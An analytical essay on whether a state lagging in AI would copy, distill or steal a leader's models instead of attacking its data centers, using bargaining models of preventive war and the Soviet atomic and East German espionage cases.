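# Fast following, distillation and model theft as alternatives to attacking an AI leader

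## A lagging state's choice between attacking, copying, stealing and waiting

Governments and security analysts increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power. If an advanced enough system would let one country outproduce or outfight the others, a country that falls behind has reason to worry about how the leader will use it. The lagging country could attack by hacking, sabotaging or bombing the leader's data centers before the leader finishes such a system. It could also imitate the methods that the leader's researchers publish, train its own models on the answers from the leader's models, steal the models themselves, or wait. Why would a state that fears a rival's lead copy or steal instead of attacking?

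The usual argument is that attacking a powerful rival is expensive and dangerous, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents a large loss. A state that can catch up cheaply expects a smaller or shorter loss, so it has less reason to attack.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* perhaps states this claim most directly. ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. Delaney argues that a large lead may never open up if AI progress is fairly slow, or if the laggard can keep stealing models even after the leader's progress has begun to accelerate. Without a large lead, the laggard has no domination to fear and no need to attack. Delaney lists this among several reasons to doubt that China would attack a US program, but does not treat it as decisive. He estimates about a 60 percent chance of Chinese attacks that delay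 US development by at least six months if Chinese leaders expect American superintelligence to leave them almost powerless.

### The motive for a preventive attack

A preventive attack is meant to stop a future loss of relative power, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. Writers on AI use the words loosely. For example, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls a strike on an unfinished superintelligence project "preemptive", although it is preventive by these definitions.

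The attacker wants to avoid an unfavorable power shift, meaning an expected change in a state's chance of winning a war and therefore in what it can obtain by bargaining. A lagging state can fear this shift even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. If it would lose a war that it could once have fought to a draw, it will have to give way in disputes over territory or trade that never lead to fighting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage.

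The leader could promise not to exploit its position, but a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, so its promises may not prevent war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this commitment problem for the United States. A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty puts the government's reputation at stake, but an aggressive government could make the same pledge and break it once it had the upper hand, since the gains from dominance might far exceed the damage to its reputation. Officials who made the pledge sincerely may also leave office, or change their minds once dominance is within reach. A laggard therefore has reason to want protection that does not depend on the leader's promises, and comparable AI systems of its own might provide it.

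*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a paper from the American research organization RAND, names four variables that matter to a state weighing an attack: the character of the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, the losses and expense they would bring, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. Being able to catch up cheaply mainly affects the first of these. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in *Import AI 430* and adds that if AI spreads slowly into economies and armed forces, leaders may feel that they have time to catch up and are not falling permanently behind.

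Some kinds of attack are far riskier for the attacker than others. Delaney ranks attacks by severity, from cyberattacks on data centers through covert sabotage (such as paying local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables) and the assassination of researchers, up to missile strikes and nuclear detonations. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something outwardly harmless, although they allow that a government might run the risk if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage. The argument that a lagging state can catch up cheaply is strongest against these violent options, which only the prospect of a very large loss could justify. It is much weaker against a cyberattack that the victim cannot trace. Such an attack carries little risk for the attacker, so a state that is fairly confident of catching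 up might still try one to slow the leader down.

### Three routes to catching up

How much of the gap a lagging state can close depends on what it copies. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the outputs.

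Developers need computing power, or compute, both to train a model and to run it. Training takes a very large amount of compute before anyone can use the model. Once the model is finished, each use takes additional compute, and the total grows with the number of copies running and the length of their tasks. A lagging state may be able to avoid the compute needed for training, but it still needs enough to run the model.

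| Route | What the laggard copies | What it must still supply | Can the leader withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast following | Published methods and design ideas, and the knowledge that a capability is achievable | Researchers, data, and compute both to train a model and to run it | In part. The leader can publish less and restrict chip sales, but it cannot recall ideas already in circulation |
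| Distillation | The outputs of the leader's model | A student model, a way to query the teacher at scale, and compute to train the student and run it | Yes, while the weights stay private. The leader can close accounts, show users less or keep its best model off the market |
| Theft of weights or secrets | The file of weights, or unpublished code and training methods | For weights, engineers and compute to run the model; for methods, training compute as well | The thief never had permission. Better security can stop the next theft but cannot undo the last one |

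Fast following means reaching a capability soon after the leader through imitation and independent work, at lower cost than going first. The saving comes largely from the leader's mistakes, since the follower can skip ideas the leader tried and dropped. Much of what the follower uses comes from algorithmic diffusion, the spread of training methods and design ideas between developers. Waiting is a serious option because this diffusion continues even if the laggard makes no special effort. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves gradually, the gains will probably spread across borders, and a state could stay competitive without working at the frontier.

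In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The laggard sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to imitate its answers, without ever seeing the teacher's weights. Distillation depends more on the leader's decisions than the other routes do, because the laggard needs access to the leader's product. Attacking the leader could also end distillation, since a missile strike that destroyed the leader's data centers would take the teacher offline.

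Theft can take the laggard furthest in a single step. Katzke and Futerman write that stolen weights could let a rival close technological gaps quickly and "at minimal cost", though they expect this to cancel only some of the lead. They also see a dilemma for the leader, since a rival that can't steal from a well-secured project may attack it instead. Even after a successful theft, the laggard would need enough chips to run the model, so matching its rival's best model would not by itself match its rival's power. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even with the same models as the United States. If two states hold identical weights but one has ten times as many chips, that state can run roughly ten times as many copies and set them to work on cyber operations, weapons design or the next generation of AI.

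A leader could also try to reduce the danger of attack by making it easier for the laggard to catch up. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, contributor Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting a preventive strike into defense, threats of retaliation, and positive inducements. Technology-sharing agreements are one such inducement, because they could make the status quo more attractive to the laggard than an attack.

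A state can also combine these options. Delaney observes that even a successful defense against sabotage would take the leader time and money, and that the delay could help China catch up. A lagging state might therefore narrow the gap by combining low-level attacks, which slow the leader, with copying, which improves its own model.

### Why the United States and China are the usual example

Most of this literature treats the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. They are the two countries at the forefront of AI development, both have nuclear weapons, and their dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, could lead to war. Delaney does the same for simplicity but says that the logic applies to any pair of rivals, including these two with the roles reversed. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a US program, since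 it cannot otherwise compete in AI. This follows the same logic as the core claim, because a state without a realistic way to catch up loses less by turning to force.

Treating the leader as a single actor is a simplification, because private companies build the American models, but it may not mislead much about how a rival would reason. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

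The leader has motives to attack as well as the laggard. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low overall, but found preventive war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve an AGI monopoly than as an attempt to prevent one. This judgment rests on scenarios, since nobody has yet had such a monopoly to defend. It suggests that cheap copying can do only so much to prevent war, because the copying that reassures a laggard also threatens the leader's position.

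### Conditions for the claim to hold

Catching up can remove a lagging state's motive to attack only if it is affordable, the state expects to manage it, and it is faster than the leader's conversion time. Conversion time is how long a leader needs to turn an AI lead into a lasting military, economic or political advantage.

The natural measure of a laggard's speed is the capability lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and the laggard reaching it, but a constant lag can hide a growing gap in capabilities. Delaney stresses that this gap is what counts, and that no single threshold exists at which a head start of a week would bring supremacy. A laggard that always trails by six months is half a year's improvement behind when progress is steady. If AI systems took over AI research and a year's worth of progress at the old pace began to arrive every month, the same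 lag would put it six years' worth behind. Patell and Guest mention this kind of compounding as one way a small American lead could become much larger.

A lagging state may prefer spending many billions on chips and salaries to catch up over fighting a war with a nuclear power. A poorer state, or one that cannot buy advanced chips at any price, could judge the options differently.

The laggard also has to believe that it can catch up. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers think the technology can do, rather than what it can actually do. Their beliefs about their own prospects matter in the same way. A state that could close the gap but does not expect to has the same motive to attack as one that cannot. Patell and Guest describe the opposite case, in which rivals expect an American advantage to be temporary. Such rivals would need American restraint to last only until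 the strategic situation changed. Rendall and his co-authors report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, but warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. They also note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that did so would have no motive to attack, so peace alone is weak evidence that the prospect of catching up restrains a laggard.

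Views differ most on the conversion time. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it both produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it could undermine deterrence. He argues that an attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could answer with decoys, randomized deployments and other ways of delivering its warheads. If Fearon is right, a laggard may have years to catch up, but only if it has nuclear weapons.

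If he is wrong, timing becomes the laggard's main problem. A preventive attack has to come before the leader has built the system and secured its advantage, and every month spent copying leaves less time to attack. If copying falls short, the laggard would face its original choice again, with less time and a stronger opponent.

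## Formal models of how catching up changes the decision to attack

Game theorists treat preventive war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed how an expected power shift can rule out every such settlement. His model also gives how large the shift must be before a declining state does better by attacking, so it can show how much a lagging state would have to catch up to prefer peace. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before one state builds it.

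### The bargaining model of preventive war

Two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, without end. The benefit might be territory, trade or influence over other countries. The rising state proposes a division in each period, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit from then on. The declining state would win with probability p if it fought now, but only with probability p − Δ from the next period onward, so Δ is the size of the power shift. War costs the declining state c in every period. (Fearon charges a single cost at the start, which gives the same result if it equals the value of paying c forever.)

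Both states value future benefits less than present ones. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth 90 percent of the same benefit today. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

The condition for war follows in four steps:

1. If the declining state fights now, it expects p − c in every period, which is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ).
2. If it waits, the rising state will later offer it only as much as it could get by fighting at its reduced odds, which is p − Δ − c per period. Seen from today, those later periods are worth δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ).
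3. The most that the rising state can offer to prevent an attack is the whole benefit in the current period, which is 1. Because of the commitment problem, promises of more in later periods are worthless. The best peaceful outcome is therefore worth 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ).
4. Fighting beats this when (p − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives:

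**δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)**

The left side is the loss of power, discounted because it starts one period from now. The right side is the compensation the rising state can offer before the shift. It equals the gap between the whole benefit and the p − c the declining state could get by fighting, multiplied by the weight of a single period.

Suppose the two states are evenly matched, so p is 0.5, and c is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. The right side is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, so the declining state attacks if Δ is greater than about 0.067. With a shift of 0.30, it attacks because fighting now is worth 4, while the best peaceful outcome is worth 1.9. With a shift of 0.05, peace can be worth up to 4.15, so the declining state accepts a settlement. For an AI laggard, a shift of 0.30 would mean that the leader's new system turned an even contest into one that the laggard would lose four times in five.

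Fearon uses Germany in 1914 as an example of a state that feared a worse peace. Its leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilize Austria-Hungary, even if Russia never attacked Germany or Austria-Hungary.

The cost of war has little effect on the threshold in Fearon's model. Tripling c from 0.1 to 0.3 raises it only from 0.067 to 0.089. This is because the rising state makes all the proposals and offers the declining state only what it would get by fighting, so the declining state bears the cost of war through concessions even if nobody fights. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining state makes the offers and so keeps what both sides save by avoiding war. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefit, and a sufficiently patient declining state attacks when the shift Δ satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. If war destroys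 a fifth of the benefit, Δ must exceed 0.25, whereas in Fearon's model the threshold falls toward zero as states become more patient. Whether a costly war deters a laggard from attacking therefore depends partly on whether the laggard expects to share in the gains from peace.

### Sudden and gradual shifts

Powell also derives a more general condition that covers preventive wars, wars over the advantage of striking first, and some disputes over strategic territory. Each state can guarantee itself a certain amount by force. The bargaining surplus is what remains of the total to be divided after subtracting both states' amounts, and the states can use it to make concessions that avoid fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising state can guarantee itself grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next.

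Because the condition applies to each period separately, the speed of a shift matters as well as its total size. In the example above, a sudden shift of 0.30 leads to war. If the same shift arrives in six steps of 0.05, the rising state can compensate its rival for each step, and the rival never gains by attacking. A laggard may therefore have less reason to attack if copying the leader slows its decline, even if it keeps losing ground.

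A period in the model is the time the rising state has to offer compensation before the shift arrives. Suppose δ is 0.9 for a year, but the whole shift comes within a month. The rising state can then offer at most the entire benefit for one month, and the threshold falls from 0.067 to about 0.005. A very fast acceleration of AI progress would be dangerous in this model because it would leave almost no time to compensate the laggard for what it was about to lose.

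### A simple example of copying and attacking

Fearon's model has no option to copy, but a cruder calculation can include one. In a purely illustrative example, a laggard loses 1 unit for every month its rival stays ahead, and it expects the lead to last 24 months. Attacking adds a loss of 10 units and has an even chance of removing the lead. Copying adds a loss of 1 unit and cuts the lead to 6 months. A second version of the example assumes a conversion time of 4 months and adds a permanent loss of 200 units if the lead lasts longer than that.

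| Laggard's choice | Expected cost if the lead does no lasting harm | Expected cost if a lead of over 4 months brings a permanent loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 24 | 224 |
| Attack | 10 + half of 24 = 22 | 10 + half of 224 = 122 |
| Copy | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 206 = 207 |
| Copy and attack | 11 + half of 6 = 14 | 11 + half of 206 = 114 |

A laggard that cannot copy does better by attacking in both versions, though only slightly better if the lead does no lasting harm. In that version, a laggard that can copy does not attack, because the remaining loss is too small to justify it. With these numbers, an attack is worthwhile only if the laggard would otherwise lose more than 20 units, and it loses only 6 from a 6-month lead. When the conversion time is 4 months, copying still leaves the laggard exposed to nearly the whole loss, so it copies and attacks.

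A fairly small chance of lasting domination can give the laggard reason to attack even after copying has narrowed the lead. If the laggard has cut the lead to 6 months, a 7 percent chance of permanently losing 200 units is enough to bring its expected loss to 20, the point at which an attack becomes worthwhile.

A deniable cyberattack that cost only 2 units and had the same even chance of success would be worthwhile whenever the laggard expected to lose more than 4 units. A laggard that had already cut the lead to 6 months would still attack, because doing so would lower its expected cost from 7 to 6.

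### When the leader has the motive to attack

So far the laggard has been the declining state. Once the leader has its new system, the laggard could erode the leader's advantage by copying it, so the same formula applies to the leader. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.8. The right side of the condition becomes 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 + 0.1), or 0.03, and the threshold falls to a shift of about 0.033, half the threshold for an evenly matched state. If copying would bring the leader's probability of winning back to 0.5, the shift would be 0.3, nine times the threshold.

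A strong state has a lower threshold because its rival has less to offer. An evenly matched state expects 0.4 per period from fighting, so receiving the whole benefit for one period would give it 0.6 more. The leader expects 0.7 from fighting, so the laggard can offer it only 0.3 more.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study this situation directly. One state has a new military technology and its rival is trying to copy it. The rival succeeds in each period with probability λ, so neither side knows when the shift will come. The two states take turns making proposals, and war is costly for both. If each side's cost is c, their condition for the leader to attack becomes:

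**Δ > 2c + (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)/(δλ)**

The shift now has to exceed the combined cost of war to both sides, the 2c in the formula. In the model, the leader can keep the whole benefit until its rival succeeds. After that, it gives up only as much as the rival could win by fighting, so it keeps what both sides save by avoiding war. The threshold also rises if copying is unlikely, because the leader can expect to keep its monopoly for a long time without a war.

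At p = 0.8, with the other numbers unchanged and copying certain by the next period, the leader's threshold is about 0.233 instead of 0.033. It would still attack to prevent a shift of 0.30, but it would tolerate that shift if its rival had less than a one-in-three chance of success per period. Bas and Coe note that espionage can make copying more likely once someone has the technology. Theft could therefore reassure a laggard while pushing the leader across its threshold for war. Burdette and Demelash saw the same danger in a leader defending an AGI monopoly.

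Bas and Coe use the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand as an example. Maori tribes in the north obtained guns from European traders first and attacked tribes that had none. According to Bas and Coe, the armed tribes expected their neighbors to have guns soon and fought while their advantage lasted. The case fits the model, although the tribes could also have attacked because long-range raiding was easy or simply because they had the opportunity.

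### How a later war can cancel the benefit of copying

The laggard's present position is closer to another part of Bas and Coe's model, in which neither state has the technology yet but one is more likely to get it first. The decision to attack then depends on the expected shift in power, averaged over who might succeed in the next period. If being the only state with the technology raises the chance of victory by 0.30, and both states having it restores the original balance, the laggard's expected loss is 0.30 times the difference between the two states' chances of getting the technology in that period. If the leader's chance is 50 percent and the laggard's is 10 percent, the loss is 0.12. Raising the laggard's chance to 40 percent, for example by giving it access to the leader's methods, cuts the loss to 0.03.

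This is the formal version of the claim that catching up weakens the motive to attack. But Bas and Coe add that a state may attack before anyone has the technology, because it expects a war later, once one side has a monopoly to defend. This motive was absent from earlier models because power in them always shifted in the same direction, so the favored state had no reason to fight.

Extending the earlier numbers shows how such a fear can defeat the purpose of copying. Two evenly matched states each lose 0.1 per period if they go to war. The leader will have its system in the next period, which cuts the laggard's chance of winning to 0.2. The laggard will copy the system one period later, which brings its chance back to 0.5. The leader makes all the proposals.

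During its single period of superiority, the leader can fight, which is worth 7, or let the laggard catch up, which is worth at most 6.4, so it fights. The laggard foresees this. If it waits, it can get the whole benefit for one period followed by a war at poor odds, worth 1.9 in total, whereas attacking immediately has an expected value of 4. It therefore attacks, even though it knows that it could match the leader's system after a single period.

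Suppose instead that war lowers each side's payoff by 0.2 per period. Fighting is then worth 6 to the leader, while letting the laggard catch up can be worth 7.3, so the leader accepts the loss of its monopoly. The laggard can get up to 3.43 by waiting and copying, compared with 3 by attacking, so it stays at peace. If it couldn't copy, it would still attack, because waiting would be worth only 1. In this example, fast copying keeps the laggard at peace only if war is harmful enough to deter the leader too.

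Fearon's analysis supports the idea of sharing technology to prevent an attack, since a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes followed this logic when they let rivals make compensating gains after one of them acquired territory. Tolerating distillation or releasing open-weight models could have a similar effect. Bas and Coe doubt that transfers of territory and other resources could offset a truly consequential technology, because concessions that large would threaten the survival of the state making them. Sharing the technology itself might avoid this problem, since it would shrink the gap directly, but the leader would have to value peace more than its monopoly.

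### Attacks when progress is hard to observe

A leader that sees its rival catching up can wait before attacking. Bas and Coe consider a variant in which the chance of successful copying rises over time. Early on, the leader prefers to put off the losses from a war because its monopoly will probably last a while. As the rival gets closer, the case for attacking grows stronger, because the rival might succeed sooner than expected and make a preventive attack too late.

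Bas and Coe suggest that this happened to the United States between 1945 and 1949. American intelligence generally expected a Soviet atomic bomb by 1953, with a small chance of an earlier test, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Other scholars argue that the United States held back because a war would have been immoral or too expensive. Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot settle the question. But they argue that weak military preparations in those years do not prove that the cost of war was decisive, since a government that thought it had several more years would also have delayed preparing.

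By the same reasoning, the copying state has a motive for secrecy. A leader that could watch every step could wait to attack until the copying state was one period away from success. If the leader sees nothing, it has to spread its estimate of when the copying state will succeed over many possible dates, and the danger may never seem urgent enough to justify a war.

The argument also applies with the roles reversed, to a laggard watching the leader approach a decisive system. The laggard can postpone an attack and copy what it can in the meantime. Its restraint would not show that copying had satisfied it, because it might be waiting to attack until the leader seemed close to success.

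Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, extend the analysis to a state that chooses whether to invest in nuclear weapons while a rival imperfectly observes its efforts. Without a deal to stop the program, the rival waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. Chance partly determines when the program advances and when the rival finds out. Possible results include surprise proliferation, crises over suspected progress and "mistaken" preventive wars. Better intelligence does not necessarily reduce overall risk. According to the Chicago Policy Review's summary, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, measures such as improved intelligence and sabotage can have counterintuitive effects, and a policy that discourages one potential proliferator may encourage another.

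*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, focuses on whether a rival can tell that a state is arming at all. If the rival can see the decision to arm and would respond with a preventive war, the state gains nothing by arming and peace holds. If the state can arm in secret, it may hope to finish before its rival can act. The rival knows this and may attack without proof that the state is arming. Bas and Coe describe an earlier version of this work in which the state only sometimes arms and its rival only sometimes attacks, so neither can be sure what the other will do.

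A rival could rationally attack a state that turns out to be innocent. Suppose the rival would lose 40 units if the state had a secret program, and 10 units by carrying out a fully reliable attack. It then does better by attacking whenever it thinks a program is more than 25 percent likely. If its estimates are accurate, about three in four attacks made close to that threshold would hit a state that had no program.

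The large national AI efforts are not secret, so Bas and Coe's models, in which the uncertainty is about a rival's progress, probably describe the race better than Debs and Monteiro's. Debs and Monteiro's problem is closer to that of theft, where a leader may be unable to tell whether a rival has already taken its model weights, and may act on the suspicion.

### Assumptions that fit AI badly

In Fearon's model, and in Bas and Coe's, a war settles the dispute permanently. An attack on data centers probably would not, since the leader could rebuild and its researchers would still know how to train the model. Suppose a successful attack in the simple cost example delayed the leader by only 6 months. An attack with an even chance of success would then save the laggard 3 units on average and cost 10, so the laggard would not attack a leader 24 months ahead if that lead did no lasting harm.

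A temporary delay is much more useful if the laggard is close behind and the conversion time is short. If the leader is still 6 months ahead after the laggard copies it, and the laggard loses permanently once the lead has lasted more than 4 months, a 2-month delay would be enough. Copying combined with an attack that caused this delay would cost 116 units, slightly more than the 114 for an attack that removed the lead entirely. Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model. They argue that states would launch them for the same reasons as full wars, and that the choice between the two would depend on their cost and effectiveness.

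Fearon's version also assumes a single shift in power, with a size and date that both sides know. AI developers release new models continually, and it is unclear how much any one model would change a war. Bas and Coe expect this uncertainty to make early attacks less likely, because most new technologies have modest effects on the balance of power. Their argument is weaker if leaders have already decided that superintelligence will be an exception. When Bas and Coe ran computer simulations of a variant with repeated new technologies, more frequent shifts made war more likely, because a state with a temporary advantage had less time to use it.

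The assumption that both sides agree about the odds of winning may also not hold. Fearon describes how Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining its plans, because this would have made the plans less likely to work. States with secret AI-enabled cyberweapons would have the same difficulty, because demonstrating a weapon that depends on an unknown software flaw gives the victim a chance to repair the flaw. A laggard might therefore underestimate what the leader could do, and the leader might misjudge how well the laggard could respond.

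Bas and Coe assume that neither side controls the probability of copying. They defend this assumption for technologies that are cheap relative to their benefits and that arms control agreements cannot reliably stop. An AI leader has more influence over the probability, because it can at least partly obstruct all three routes to catching up. Lowering the probability reduces the leader's motive to attack, because its monopoly will probably last longer. But it also increases the loss of power that the laggard expects, which may restore the laggard's reason to attack.

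## Historical cases of states that copied or stole a rival's technology

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union used spies to help copy them. This is probably the best-known case of a laggard using theft to close a dangerous gap, and the two countries did not go to war. Bas and Coe use those years to explain why a leader might put off an attack.

### What espionage gave the Soviet atomic program

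Soviet researchers first learned from a 1940 New York Times article how far American and German nuclear work had advanced, according to Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the historian David Holloway. In September 1941, a Soviet spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British project who worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos from 1944, provided even more valuable information. He described implosion, a way of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing its core with conventional explosives. Others spied on the American project too, and historians identified the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

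Soviet engineers used Fuchs's descriptions to build a near copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. They tested it on August 29, 1949, 49 months after the first American test.

The design was useless without plutonium, which the Soviet Union had to make itself. It built a reactor to do so near Chelyabinsk in the southern Urals, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. A research project based on Russian publications, also titled *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, credits the country's outstanding pre-war nuclear physics and a planned economy that could concentrate people, materials and money on one goal. Despite these advantages, the Soviet Union did not test a second atomic bomb until more than two years after its first.

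The National Security Archive estimates that intelligence saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two, which implies that without spies the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb in about 1950 or 1951. The estimate is uncertain. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes a bitter dispute within Russia over how much credit belongs to the intelligence services and how much to the scientists.

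Stolen information was less useful for the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs passed on early American ideas, and Soviet physicists tried until early 1954 to make one of those designs work, but it never did. The hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1953 used an original Soviet design. The physicist Hans Bethe had told the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1952 that every important point of the early American program had proved wrong, so anyone who followed Fuchs's information would fail in the same way. A thief who takes unfinished research may therefore copy the leader's mistakes.

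### The American debate about preventive war

Some American officers and officials wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could threaten the United States with atomic weapons. Gentile (2000) found the idea in classified memos, official reports and lectures in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had helped evaluate the atomic tests at Bikini, argued in an April 1948 memo for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that bombing an enemy's capacity to produce air power was a form of defense, because no other defense would stop most of the enemy's bombers.

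The proposal also reached President Truman. In December 1947 the board evaluating the Bikini tests, led by Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that the armed forces be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The wording covered preventive as well as pre-emptive attacks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put brackets around these paragraphs so that Truman would consider them carefully. They told him the choice was political, but did not argue against the recommendation.

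Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile attributes this partly to the American ideal of not striking first and partly to uncertainty about what would justify an attack, including whether a Soviet bomb would be reason enough by itself. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". The memoirs are imperfect evidence of his reasoning at the time, since Gentile argues that Truman projected the later doctrine of deterrence onto years when military planners were mainly working out how to win.

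An attack might also have failed to settle the conflict. The Harmon Report, a military study, concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might strengthen it. Other studies found that Soviet forces could easily overrun much of Western Europe. American planners could not count on a war ending the competition for good, as it does in Bas and Coe's model.

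American leaders also thought they had more time. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that predictions of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb ranged from two years to 20 years to never. The first Soviet test came nearly three years earlier than American experts had forecast. As Bas and Coe's argument about delay implies, it is hard to tell whether the United States had rejected a preventive attack or only postponed the decision.

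Two of the most public calls for war came about a year after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson then recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. The Soviet Union's catching up had not ended American interest in attacking it, perhaps because it still had few bombs.

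The Soviet bomb also gave the United States a reason to speed up. Holloway writes that supporters of the hydrogen bomb won the argument in January 1950 by pointing to the unexpectedly early Soviet test and warning that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Paul Nitze, who led the drafting of the national security strategy NSC-68 that spring, thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in *America's Cold Warrior*. The Communist victory in China also influenced the mood in Washington.

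### Whether theft kept the peace

The absence of a war does not show that stealing the bomb removed a Soviet motive to attack, because the Soviet Union could not have stopped the American program anyway. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, points out that potential enemies were far away and could not invade the United States. The Soviet army could have marched into Western Europe, but this would not have closed the laboratory at Los Alamos. A lagging state that cannot attack the leader's program will try to copy it whether or not the prospect of catching up reassures it.

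A lagging AI power today might have cyberweapons, saboteurs and long-range missiles that could reach a data center, so the Soviet case provides little evidence about whether such a state would copy or attack. It is more informative about the leader, since the United States did have the means to attack and held back while the Soviet Union worked to break its nuclear monopoly. But the United States did not know how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb, and an AI leader might know much more about its rival's progress.

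### East German industrial espionage

The Soviet bomb was a single project, so it gives only a rough idea of how much theft can narrow a wider technological gap. East Germany's spying on West German industry allows a better estimate. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent home. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate how much spying narrowed the productivity gap between the two countries from 1970 to 1989.

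They matched keywords in the database to 16 industries, which gave them 151,627 usable items. For each industry they calculated total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labor and capital produces. They then tested whether industries that received more information relative to their output over three years narrowed the productivity gap with their West German counterparts over the next three. They controlled for each industry's long-run trend, the initial gap, and patent applications, a measure of open research.

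Glitz and Meyersson (2017) found that a typical increase in the flow of information (one standard deviation) reduced the gap between East and West Germany by about 7 percentage points on a logarithmic scale. The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up or fall behind anyway, so they ran one test using only informants already in place in 1970, and another using the loss of information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects. Stasi information had no similar effect on the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive it.

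The published paper estimates that, without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper's estimate was about 6 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Even the larger estimate is small compared with the gap that remained. The working paper puts East German productivity at about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989. Applying the published estimate to that figure suggests that it would have been about 30 percent without the spying.

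Electronics was the Stasi's main target and the fastest-moving field, and it may be the closest parallel to AI. In November 1986, the optical company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered material on it in 1988. East Germany still fell further behind. West German productivity in electronics rose from about 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, though Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have reached 6.6 times without espionage.

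The benefits of the theft came mainly from a small number of high-quality items. They were largest in industries already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could make better use of what they received. This suggests that a state a few months behind in AI would be better able to use stolen research than one years behind.

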